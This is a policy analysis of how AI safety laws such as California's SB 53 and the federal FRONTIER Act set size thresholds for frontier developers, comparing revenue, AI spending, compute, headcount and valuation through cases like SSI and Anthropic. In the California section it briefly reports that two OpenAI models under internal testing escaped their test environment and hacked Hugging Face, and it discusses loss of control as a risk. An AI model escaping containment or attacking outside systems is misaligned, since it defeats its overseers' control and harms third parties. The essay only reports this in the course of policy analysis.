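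Small firms sometimes cannot afford to comply. Bradford argues that this alone does not justify an exemption. A firm that would close under the rule should be exempt only if society's loss from the closure would be greater than the harm the rule would prevent. Closing a promising AI laboratory could be a large loss, but a laboratory that can pay for a frontier training run is unlikely to close over $2 million.

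### What changes when firms can adjust

In Bradford's basic calculation, each firm's output stays the same regardless of the rule. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, lets firms choose how much to produce and whether to operate at all. In this model, the regulator can see a firm's output but not how efficient the firm is. Every unit of output causes some harm, and compliance reduces that harm without eliminating it.

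Raising the exemption threshold in this model affects harm in two ways. Some regulated firms shrink to qualify, so they produce fewer units but each unit is more harmful. Firms that were already exempt, but held down their output to stay that way, can now produce more unregulated output. Total harm can therefore go up or down.

Kaplow also found that having no exemption can be best, no matter how expensive compliance is. Suppose unregulated firms cause $1.50 of harm for every dollar of sales, while regulated firms cause very little. An exemption would let small firms operate even if they could not afford to comply, and each dollar they sold would leave society worse off.

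Compliance costs matter less than they seem to, even for firms that are indifferent between complying and shrinking. Such a firm might save $2 million in compliance costs by shrinking, but it would also lose $2 million in profit from reduced sales. These amounts cancel out, so the effect on society depends only on the change in harm.

Kaplow's model leaves out competition policy and firms' difficulty in raising money, so it does not test the argument that rules entrench incumbents. It also measures harm by output, so a lab with no sales would cause no harm in the model, even though it may be training a dangerous AI system. The theory is therefore a better guide to misuse of a commercial service than to risks inside a lab.

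### Light duties and no duties

A full exemption is only one way to reduce the burden on a small firm. Bradford gives the example of a disability-access rule that requires elevators, flashing alarms and Braille signs in large buildings, but only the signs in very small ones. Each level of duty has its own costs and benefits.

In the example where harm is 1% of output, suppose the legislature adds a lighter rule that costs $200,000 and prevents half as much harm as the full rule. The lighter rule is worthwhile for firms with at least $40 million of output, and the full rule becomes the better choice only above $360 million. Firms between $40 million and $200 million, which would otherwise be exempt, now have a duty worth its cost, and firms between $200 million and $360 million move from the full rule to the lighter one.

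A legislature can therefore defend a high threshold for full duties more easily if the lower tier prevents a substantial share of the harm. SB 53's lower tier does little to support this argument, because none of the seven basic facts it requires concerns catastrophic risk. A short statement of which dangerous capabilities the developer tested for and what it found would give the public some information about the danger, and would still take much less work than a full framework. However, Douglas and Land Pejoska found in *Regulation and small business* that while tiering can increase a regulation's net benefit, it can also discourage small firms from growing.

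### Regulating uses instead of development

Appenzeller and Perault would prefer laws that do not need a size threshold. Perault said the most common criticism of their essay was that lawmakers should pass good policy instead of exempting companies from bad policy, and he agreed it was fair. They want the law to target harmful uses of AI, with the same rules for companies of every size.

Appenzeller compares AI models to databases and web servers. Anyone can develop one, but the law restricts what people do with it. Companies that offer image generators filter the output because sexual images of children are already illegal, and small companies have to obey that law too. Regulating use avoids the problem of adding up training costs across several developers, and it would also cover small, specialized models that fall below any compute threshold.

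Relying on penalties after harm occurs is less suited to catastrophic risk. Killing people with a pathogen is already illegal, and someone prepared to do it is unlikely to be deterred by another penalty. If a model escapes its developer's control during internal testing, there may be no user to prosecute. Penalties also do little to deter a developer that could not pay them.

Appenzeller doubts these dangers are serious. In the conversation recorded after SB 53 passed, Appenzeller said models could work alone for at most a few hours on very simple tasks, and could not really innovate because they repeated information already on the internet. Both claims are now out of date, since models can complete much longer tasks and produce original research. Appenzeller also pointed out that people can download powerful models from China and elsewhere, so rules for American developers might not keep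 dangerous tools from criminals. This objection holds up better, at least where the foreign models are as capable as the American ones. But it applies to SB 53's duties on Google and OpenAI as much as to duties on a startup, so it is an argument against regulating development in general and no reason to exempt only small developers.

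## The case for measuring size by spending on AI

Supporters of an AI spending trigger agree with a16z that small developers should have lighter duties, but they would measure size by spending on AI development rather than by revenue. A revenue threshold can misjudge developers by giving lighter duties to a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on training and sells nothing, and heavier duties to a frontier developer whose sales come mostly from other products.

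Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in detail in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the paper in July 2025, nearly three months before SB 53 became law. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and now works at OpenAI, which a spending trigger would almost certainly cover.

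### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan call their approach entity-based regulation. Such a law applies to a company based on the company's characteristics, such as its spending. The duties cover everything the company does that could cause a catastrophe, not only the properties of a particular model.

They give several examples of dangers that rules about models would miss. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, which a foreign government could steal and use to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them. Testing each model on its own might reveal no serious risk.

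Rules about models, such as SB 53's transparency reports, also have to define what counts as a new model. Developers change their models constantly, and it is hard to say in advance which changes matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found in models it is training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions likely to increase those capabilities or the risk of severe harm. These reports would cover models the company never releases.

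Ball and Ramakrishnan's main analogy is with finance. American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, with requirements that vary by size, but it regulates drugs product by product. They attribute the difference to how the risk arises. A drug takes years to develop, and the manufacturer can rarely do anything to make it more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because people keep finding new ways to attack it and its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

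The analogy with banks supports regulating the whole company better than it supports exempting small ones. A large bank's size is part of the hazard, and the same may be true of an AI service with hundreds of millions of users, but a laboratory can spend $2 billion on training before it has any users. The point about procedures still applies to that laboratory, because the risk of theft, sabotage or loss of control depends on how well a company is run, and small companies can also be run badly.

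### A line at $1 billion a year

The paper's sample wording for a statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research and development means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data sets, with the aim of producing a model that can reason across many subjects at least as well as a typical person.

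Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration. Legislators could choose another amount. They could also count only spending on computing, which would leave out researchers' salaries and would probably be easier to check against invoices.

A spending trigger can take effect much earlier than a revenue threshold. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion and plans to spend $150 million a month on AI development, or $1.8 billion in its first full year. The sample wording would cover it from January. Under SB 53, it would not become a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, which might never happen. The word "plans" is the weak point in the sample wording, because a regulator would need to see the company's budget to know what it intends to spend.

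Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change less often than their models. Legislators without technical training can understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods. A high enough threshold would spare startups and let regulators concentrate on a few developers.

Measuring a company's AI spending also avoids part of a16z's objection to cost tests. If a startup spends $10 million fine-tuning another company's model, its AI spending is $10 million, and nobody has to decide what the finished model cost.

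Under a spending threshold, a regulator would also have to decide how much of a cloud company's chip purchases counted as AI development if the company trained its own models on some of the chips and rented out the rest. A developer that learned to train an equally capable model for half the money could fall below the threshold, although its model would be no safer.

### Subsidiaries and cheaper models

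A developer with a $1.6 billion budget could try to avoid a spending trigger by setting up two companies that each spend $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law already has ways of dealing with this. Courts can disregard a company's separate legal identity and hold its owners responsible, and a bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labor law sometimes treats closely connected firms as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such an attempt would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier.

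This answer works well for subsidiaries but is less complete for companies that work together without a common owner. If two independent laboratories each spent $800 million on a shared model, a rule that combined spending only for companies under common control would cover neither. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention "related entities acting in concert", and a statute with similar language could reach such a partnership, though a court would have to decide how closely the laboratories had cooperated.

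They are more worried about dangerous models that cost much less than $1 billion. If the ability to help make a biological weapon spreads to models well behind the frontier, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many developers of dangerous models. They admit that entity-based regulation might not be adequate then, and say "we do not have any very good answer" for the remaining risks.

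Their suggestions are tentative. They think a separate set of rules might cover the firms able to build such models if there were only a manageable number of them, but doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Governments could limit who may use or possess powerful models, but this would seriously restrict personal liberty and might have little effect unless other countries did the same. They most confidently support investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse of AI.

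They also argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, because the most advanced systems would pose risks that cheaper ones did not. That is a reason to regulate the largest developers, but not a reason to exempt a laboratory that has trained a frontier model for $300 million. Under the sample wording alone, that laboratory would have no duties, not even the basic ones in SB 53.

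### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that legislators could combine tests of size, covering either developers that meet every test or developers that meet any one of them. Adding a test can only reduce the number of developers covered if they must meet every test, and can only increase it if meeting one is enough.

**Example: four developers and two lines**

Suppose four companies have each trained a frontier model, and the law sets thresholds of $500 million a year in revenue and $1 billion a year in AI spending.

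| Developer | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | Revenue *and* spending | Revenue *or* spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-revenue lab | $0 | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| Software company | $2 billion | $300 million | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| Technology giant | $100 billion | $20 billion | Full duties | Full duties |
| Small lab | $50 million | $200 million | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |

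Only the giant has full duties if "and" joins the two thresholds, but the pre-revenue lab and the software company have them too if the word is "or". A summary that lists the thresholds without that word therefore leaves out the most important part.

The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how easily a company can avoid the rules. If the rules cover only companies above both the sales and the spending thresholds, a company can avoid them by staying below either one. A laboratory with rich investors, for example, might delay selling anything. If exceeding either threshold is enough, a company has to keep both its sales and its spending down, which will make it hard to stay at the frontier.

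Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal would have covered any developer that crossed either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold. California's lawmakers borrowed only the revenue threshold, so their law misses pre-revenue labs, including the biggest spenders among them, which the spending threshold would have covered.

### The FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have since put AI spending into a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft had two tiers of developer (*Congress moves at tech pace*, online commentary), and the July bill has three.

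The lowest tier in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. To fall into a higher tier, a developer must meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A very large one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Affiliates' revenue and spending count toward these totals.

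These thresholds are three-year totals, so a developer that spends evenly reaches $1 billion at about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative figure. The revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year. Under the bill, the totals are also checked on the first day of every month, so a developer that crosses both thresholds in March changes tier in April, rather than the following January as under SB 53.

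| Developer of a frontier model | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue; $3 billion of AI spending over three years | Lower tier | Lowest tier |
| $200 million of revenue a year; $2 billion of AI spending over three years | Lower tier | Large |
| $800 million of revenue a year; $600 million of AI spending over three years | Large | Lowest tier |
| $3 billion of revenue a year; $15 billion of AI spending over three years | Large | Very large |

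The second row shows the main improvement on California's law: a developer with substantial sales and very large spending is no longer exempt from the heavier duties. But the laboratory in the first row is still exempt. It could spend $3 billion or $30 billion without becoming a large frontier developer, as long as it and its affiliates sold no more than $50 million over three years. Any laboratory with a successful product would soon pass that figure. The laboratories that stay below it, which outsiders know least about, are those that keep their models to themselves.

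The requirements for the lowest tier make up for some of this. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risk assessments before or when deploying it, while California's SB 53 requires seven basic facts from small developers. Every frontier developer would also have to report critical safety incidents. The bill counts stolen model weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody has been hurt, so a small developer would have to report some dangers that it would not have to report under SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer in any tier to stop using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

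Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, undergo an annual independent audit and register with the federal government. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed organization to assess their precautions continuously. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it focused on only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spared startups. His description is roughly right about audits and continuous assessment, but a startup that trained a frontier model would still have the duties of the lowest tier.

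The text's definition of an affiliate could weaken its coverage because it refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that a developer owns directly, which would make it easy to avoid coverage by splitting a company. This is presumably a drafting mistake and would be simple to correct.

The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, which looks deliberate. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in hardware and training methods. These advances bring unremarkable models above 10^26 operations, which is a reason to raise the compute threshold. They also make dangerous capabilities cheaper to develop, which is a reason to lower the thresholds, but only Congress could do that. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted they could not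 solve this problem, and the bill would not let the regulator respond to it by extending the full duties to smaller developers.

The definition of AI spending includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer spending just under $1 billion would move closer to the heavier tier by testing its models more thoroughly. The effect is probably slight, but leaving safety work out of the definition would avoid it.

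### Other federal proposals

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full bill text to follow, according to a Targeted News Service notice. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The thresholds described above come from the July text.

Two other proposals followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, whereas the July FRONTIER Act was written to displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The comparison focuses on the regulator's powers and gives no size thresholds for any of them.

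Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A size-based exemption would matter more in this kind of law than in SB 53. Exempting a developer from a disclosure rule deprives the public of some information, but exempting it from licensing allows it to release a model that the government would have refused to approve.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also let a federal AI testing center limit how fast a developer could increase its capabilities or the resources it puts into development. The argument about scarce regulators is stronger here, because the government would have to supply qualified staff for every covered company. A spending threshold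 might be a reasonable way to decide where to send them first, although a lab with billions of dollars and no revenue yet would belong among the first.

A draft bill by Anthropic raised the opposite worry, that a law might cover too many developers. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that the bill treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

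The draft's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is the same as the European Union's and a tenth of the one in the state laws. If an Nvidia H100 chip can perform four quadrillion operations a second, as a16z says, and training runs at a tenth of that speed, 1,000 chips would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^25 operations. A well-funded startup could plausibly rent that many chips, but it would need 10,000 to reach 10^26 in the same time. Sacks is therefore right that the lower threshold could affect many more companies as computing gets cheaper, though "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, since most technology companies do not train large general-purpose models. A low compute threshold also matters less if the heavier duties depend on a spending test as well.

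Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, reports that the government would have had to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and that the draft set no standards for the independent evaluators. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. The two sets of critics could both be right, because a law can cover many developers and still require little of them.

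### California's next decision

California could introduce a spending test before Congress does. The state's Department of Technology must deliver its first assessment of SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027. The department is supposed to keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced" developers, and a laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI fits that description even if it has no customers.

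The department must also weigh whether outsiders can verify a developer's size, and here spending has no clear advantage over sales. Private companies in the United States generally do not publish their accounts, so outsiders cannot check a private laboratory's sales or its AI budget. A $3 billion funding round, however, is usually public and gives some idea of what the laboratory can spend. The rules could require a developer to certify its spending to the state, as companies already do with much of their financial information for tax purposes.

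The Carnegie Endowment returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put laws like SB 53 into practice. Ball was one of its advisers. The report's summary lists the choice of "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It does not recommend a revenue threshold, a spending threshold or any other test.

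OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, but its requests concern models rather than developer size. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law did not require disclosure of the incident.

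The episode supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that a law should cover what a company does before it releases anything. It is also relevant to pre-revenue labs, which may work for years before releasing anything. Those labs would have to comply with the monitoring duty if California added it to SB 53's incident-reporting section, which applies to every frontier developer, but a lab with $3 billion and no sales would be exempt if the state added it to the safety framework instead.

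## Whether revenue, headcount and valuation identify frontier developers

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a real company much like the hypothetical laboratory in the earlier examples, which had billions of dollars from investors and few or no sales. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI with two colleagues in June 2024 to build one product, a "safe superintelligence", roughly an AI system far more capable than people. A legislature could sort developers by revenue, headcount or valuation, and these measures give different results for SSI.

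### A laboratory with nothing to sell

The chip maker Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in July 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that the laboratory had no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon. Neither company published the amount, but CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* cites a Reuters figure of $5 billion. One of SSI's investors predicted that its first model would come out in August, but SSI had released no model, product or paper by November 25, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch. No one had reported a new valuation figure either, so the latest is still $32 billion, from April 2025.

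Even the total that SSI has raised is uncertain. Its three reported investments, of $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia, add up to $8 billion. But *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, repeats an estimate by the data company PitchBook that SSI had already raised $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, which would make the total $12 billion.

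None of this shows that SSI is a frontier developer. Its training compute is not public, and it may never have started a training run above California's compute threshold. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the deal would increase SSI's computing capacity about tenfold, which SSI expects to take 12 months. Neither company disclosed SSI's starting capacity.

SSI could probably have afforded to train a frontier model before the deal. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion training operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, less than 5% of the $3 billion in SSI's first two reported rounds. But SSI says it has been pursuing a new research direction, which may have needed only modest experiments so far, and in August FutureSearch called the company "comparatively compute-poor".

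Suppose SSI's largest training run to date took 2 × 10^25 operations, too few to make it a frontier developer. With ten times the capacity, it could perform 2 × 10^26 operations in the same time. It would become a frontier developer on the day it started that run, and outsiders would probably not notice.

### Revenue and the delay built into it

Revenue is some guide to how widely people use a paid service, but it reveals little about what a developer is training. A company usually knows its revenue within weeks of the end of the year, and a regulator can check it against audited accounts or tax returns.

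Outsiders have a harder time finding the revenue of private companies. Private U.S. companies that sell shares to investors commonly file a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form asks for a revenue range, but companies may answer "Decline to Disclose." Commercial data sites are a poor substitute. FutureSearch found an automatically generated page that listed a made-up revenue figure of $1.2 million for SSI.

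SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, which can lag far behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's annualized revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from about $100 million to about $1 billion during 2024. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, annualized revenue *t* years into 2024 was 100 × 10^*t* million dollars, and it would have passed $500 million in September. Total revenue for the year would have been (1,000 − 100) / ln 10, or about $390 million, which is below SB 53's $500 million threshold.

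Anthropic's 2025 sales were far above $500 million, so under SB 53's test it would have become a large developer in January 2026, more than 15 months after its annualized revenue reached that amount.

Most of that delay comes from using calendar years. If a law added up the previous 12 months of revenue on the first day of every month, Anthropic would have crossed $500 million around March 2025, but the law would still not cover a laboratory with no sales. The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act also uses a monthly check, although it adds up 36 months.

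### The $500 million test in earlier years

The table applies the same test to the years when today's leading developers were small, as if SB 53's revenue threshold had existed throughout.

| Developer | First calendar year above $500 million | Large from | Notable models trained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | January 2024 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 2025, if growth in 2024 was steady | January 2026 | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
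| xAI, counting only its AI sales | Very probably none through 2025 | January 2027 at the earliest | Grok 3 and Grok 4 |
| xAI, counting the revenue of X | Before xAI existed | Its founding in 2023 | None |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, in a year when its revenue was only tens of millions of dollars. GPT-4 was probably the most capable language model in the world at the time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the compute threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53. The law's revenue threshold would therefore have made no difference to OpenAI, but it would have mattered if the compute threshold had been 10^25, as it is in the European Union.

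Anthropic's case is more worrying. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On the estimate above, Anthropic would have been in SB 53's lower tier throughout 2025, assuming it had trained a frontier model (the compute for Claude Opus 4 is not public). Anthropic adopted the safeguards under its own policy, so the exemption might have changed little in practice. But another developer in that position might have been less careful, and the law would not have required it to publish a safety framework.

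This result depends on a rough estimate, and another $110 million of sales in 2024 would have reversed it. Under the $100 million threshold in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, any plausible estimate would have put Anthropic in the upper tier from January 2025.

xAI's result depends almost entirely on affiliates. It released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the model took several times 10^26 operations. In mid-2025 xAI's own sales were still running at about $100 million a year. But Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X, which had billions of dollars in annual revenue. X's advertising sales would have counted toward xAI's total even before xAI bought X in March 2025.

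The affiliate rule would have put the right company in the upper tier here, but largely by luck. A founder who didn't own a social network could have trained Grok 3 with the same investors' money and stayed in the lower tier.

SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) names Nvidia and Alphabet among the main backers of Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Each has annual revenue hundreds of times the $500 million revenue threshold, but that revenue would count toward SSI's only if the backer controlled SSI. If Nvidia bought $5 billion of new shares at SSI's April 2025 valuation, it holds about 14% of the company, well short of a majority.

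### Headcount

A headcount test can avoid the delay of a revenue test because a company knows its headcount at any time. California employers already report employee wages to the state every quarter. A regulator could use those records to count staff in the state, but they would not cover SSI's team in Tel Aviv.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on LinkedIn to estimate SSI's headcount. According to 智东西, 33 people listed SSI as their employer there in July 2026, while FutureSearch puts the staff at about 50. Secrecy probably explains much of the difference. lennxa's *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that SSI discouraged employees from mentioning the company on their profiles.

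The difference hardly matters for a legal test, because any plausible headcount threshold would exempt SSI either way. The European Union's general definition of small and medium-sized companies sets the limit at 250 employees. Peers noted in *What SSI's $5 Billion Valuation Really Means* that SSI had only 10 employees when it announced its first $1 billion in funding. If it has now raised $8 billion and employs 50 people, it has raised $160 million per employee.

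SSI's co-founder Daniel Levy presented this as a method in a comment on the Nvidia deal that Dina reported: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer." A laboratory that works this way spends its money on chips instead of staff, so its headcount may stay low while its training compute grows tenfold. OpenAI was larger but still not a big employer when it led the field. In November 2023, eight months after it released GPT-4, it had about 770 employees, while Walmart had about two million.

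### Valuation

A company's valuation is the price investors paid per share multiplied by its total number of shares. If investors pay $2 billion for a sixteenth of a company, they value it at $32 billion. The price reflects what they expect the company to be worth in the future, so a laboratory that has never had a customer can have a high valuation.

Valuation is the only one of the three proxies that would put SSI among the large developers, and it would have done so three months after the company was founded. Investors valued SSI at $5 billion in September 2024 and at $32 billion the following April.

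Outsiders learn a private company's valuation only from reports of funding rounds, and some of those reports leave it out. SSI took billions of dollars from Nvidia, and neither company disclosed the valuation. FutureSearch gives about a 40% chance that SSI's latest reported valuation will still be $32 billion at the end of 2027. A law could make developers report their valuation to the state at every round, but the figure would still go out of date between rounds.

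Valuation also picks out companies that do not develop frontier models. DensityAI, a year-old company that designs AI chips, was in talks to raise money at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Information's *Startup Founded by ex-Tesla Dojo Leaders Nears $10 Billion Valuation*. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) counted at least nine AI companies that had passed $1 billion within six months of their founding, most of them with no product or revenue. One of the nine makes robot hands. A law would exclude such companies if it applied a compute threshold as well as a valuation test.

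More basically, a company can't spend its valuation. When investors valued SSI at $32 billion, its reported funding rounds totaled $3 billion, and only that money could pay for chips or safety work. A fall in the market could also move a developer into a lower tier while its models stayed the same. The total a developer has raised from investors would be a better measure of its resources. Companies report the amount sold in an offering on Form D, so outsiders can sometimes check, although companies can arrange a sale so that they don't have to file.

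### Other young laboratories

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion, and The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports later fundraising talks at a valuation of $40 billion or more. Unlike SSI, it has products. FutureSearch mentions a fine-tuning service that people use and several of the lab's own models. The best of these models scores 31 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the tenth-ranked model scores 51, so the lab is clearly behind the frontier.

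Its computing capacity may soon be much closer. NVIDIA has agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of its newest systems for the laboratory, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt would power about 700,000 of the older H100 chips, which use roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. At the speed assumed earlier, even these could perform 10^26 operations in about four days.

Discovery Loop is at an earlier stage. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, launched it with three colleagues in August 2026. It has raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report summarized on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page. Google is an investor and, according to reports that FutureSearch cites, will supply the company's computing for at least the first year.

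If an investor provides chips to an AI developer for free or in return for shares, the developer's accounts may show little spending on computing. The developer could then train a frontier model and remain below a spending threshold, unless the law counted the computing at its market price.

Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation in October 2025. It released its flagship open-weight model a year later, according to FutureSearch.

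### Large companies that only experiment with AI

These proxies would also wrongly cover big companies in other industries. JPMorgan Chase, an American bank, has revenue of well over $100 billion a year and about 300,000 employees, but no known frontier model. Any of the three proxies used alone would place full duties on the bank, while two of them would exempt SSI. SB 53 avoids covering such companies because it applies its compute threshold first.

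A loosely worded spending test could also cover companies that aren't frontier developers. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI. A $1 billion threshold that counted every kind of AI spending would cover the bank, even if most of the money went on fraud detection and office software. Ball and Ramakrishnan's narrower sample wording would probably exclude it.

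The table applies illustrative lines for headcount and valuation, SB 53's line for revenue, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure for AI spending.

| Company | Model above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million last year | More than 250 staff | Valuation above $10 billion | AI spending above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Not public | No | No, about 50 | Yes, $32 billion in April 2025 | Not public for 2026, likely in 2027 |
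| Thinking Machines Lab | Not public | Almost certainly not | Not public | Yes, $12 billion in July 2025 | Not public for 2026, likely in 2027 |
| Discovery Loop | Not public | No, launched in August 2026 | No, 43 hires | Not public | Not public, and depends on how the law counts Google's computing |
| Reflection AI | Not public | Almost certainly not | Not public | No, $8 billion in October 2025 | Not public |
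| JPMorgan Chase | None known | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes if all AI counts, probably not if only general-purpose models do |

The two forecasts for 2027 are based on the laboratories' hardware plans. FutureSearch estimates that infrastructure on the scale SSI is planning would cost billions of dollars a year. Because Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording counts planned spending, it could cover SSI from January 2027.

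Outsiders cannot fill in much of the last column, so a spending test would depend on developers reporting the figure to the state. The revenue column is much easier to fill in, but a revenue test gives the same result for all four laboratories, even though one has 43 employees and borrowed computing and another has a gigawatt of chips on the way.

### Whether the error ends when a laboratory starts selling

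Defenders of a revenue test can reply that its mistakes are temporary. Training frontier models is so expensive that a laboratory must eventually sell something, and a successful model can bring in $500 million quickly. OpenAI's revenue rose from tens of millions of dollars in 2022 to well over $500 million in 2023. A laboratory without customers also has no public users who could misuse its model.

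This reply is fairly convincing for a company that starts selling as soon as it has a good model. It is less convincing for SSI, which set out to avoid ordinary product releases. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will publish nothing before the end of 2028, and expects it to match the best models of the time around June 2030, still without a public release. FutureSearch admits that SSI is hard to predict, so these figures are informed guesses. But if they are roughly right, SSI could have one of the world's most capable models for years with no revenue.

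A developer may remain exempt even after it starts selling. Reflection AI has already released its main model, but FutureSearch's central forecast puts the company's annualized revenue at $35 million at the end of 2027, and the top of the forecast range is $350 million. Because the model is open-weight, Reflection's revenue may remain small even if many people use it. A developer like this could stay below $500 million indefinitely.

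Exempting Thinking Machines Lab has probably done the public little harm so far, because its models are well behind the leading ones. That could change after its new computing capacity arrives, and its sales may not have caught up by then.

Investors may push SSI to release a product sooner. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some of them were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward one, and Sutskever has said that even a direct path to superintelligence would involve some gradual release. But Nvidia's $5 billion also lets the company go longer without customers. Under a revenue test, the start of SSI's full duties would depend on its business plan and its investors' patience, and it could pass 10^26 operations long before then.

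## Whether capability can be measured well enough to set legal duties

Revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory is training, so a legislature might prefer to base duties on what the laboratory's models can do. It would then need a measure that developers can apply to themselves and that would stand up in court. The main candidates are the amount of computation used in training, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and how widely the model is used.

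### Three measures and three criteria

Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for California, advised against using generic measures of firm size. They suggest judging a threshold by when a developer learns the quantity it is based on, how well that quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it.

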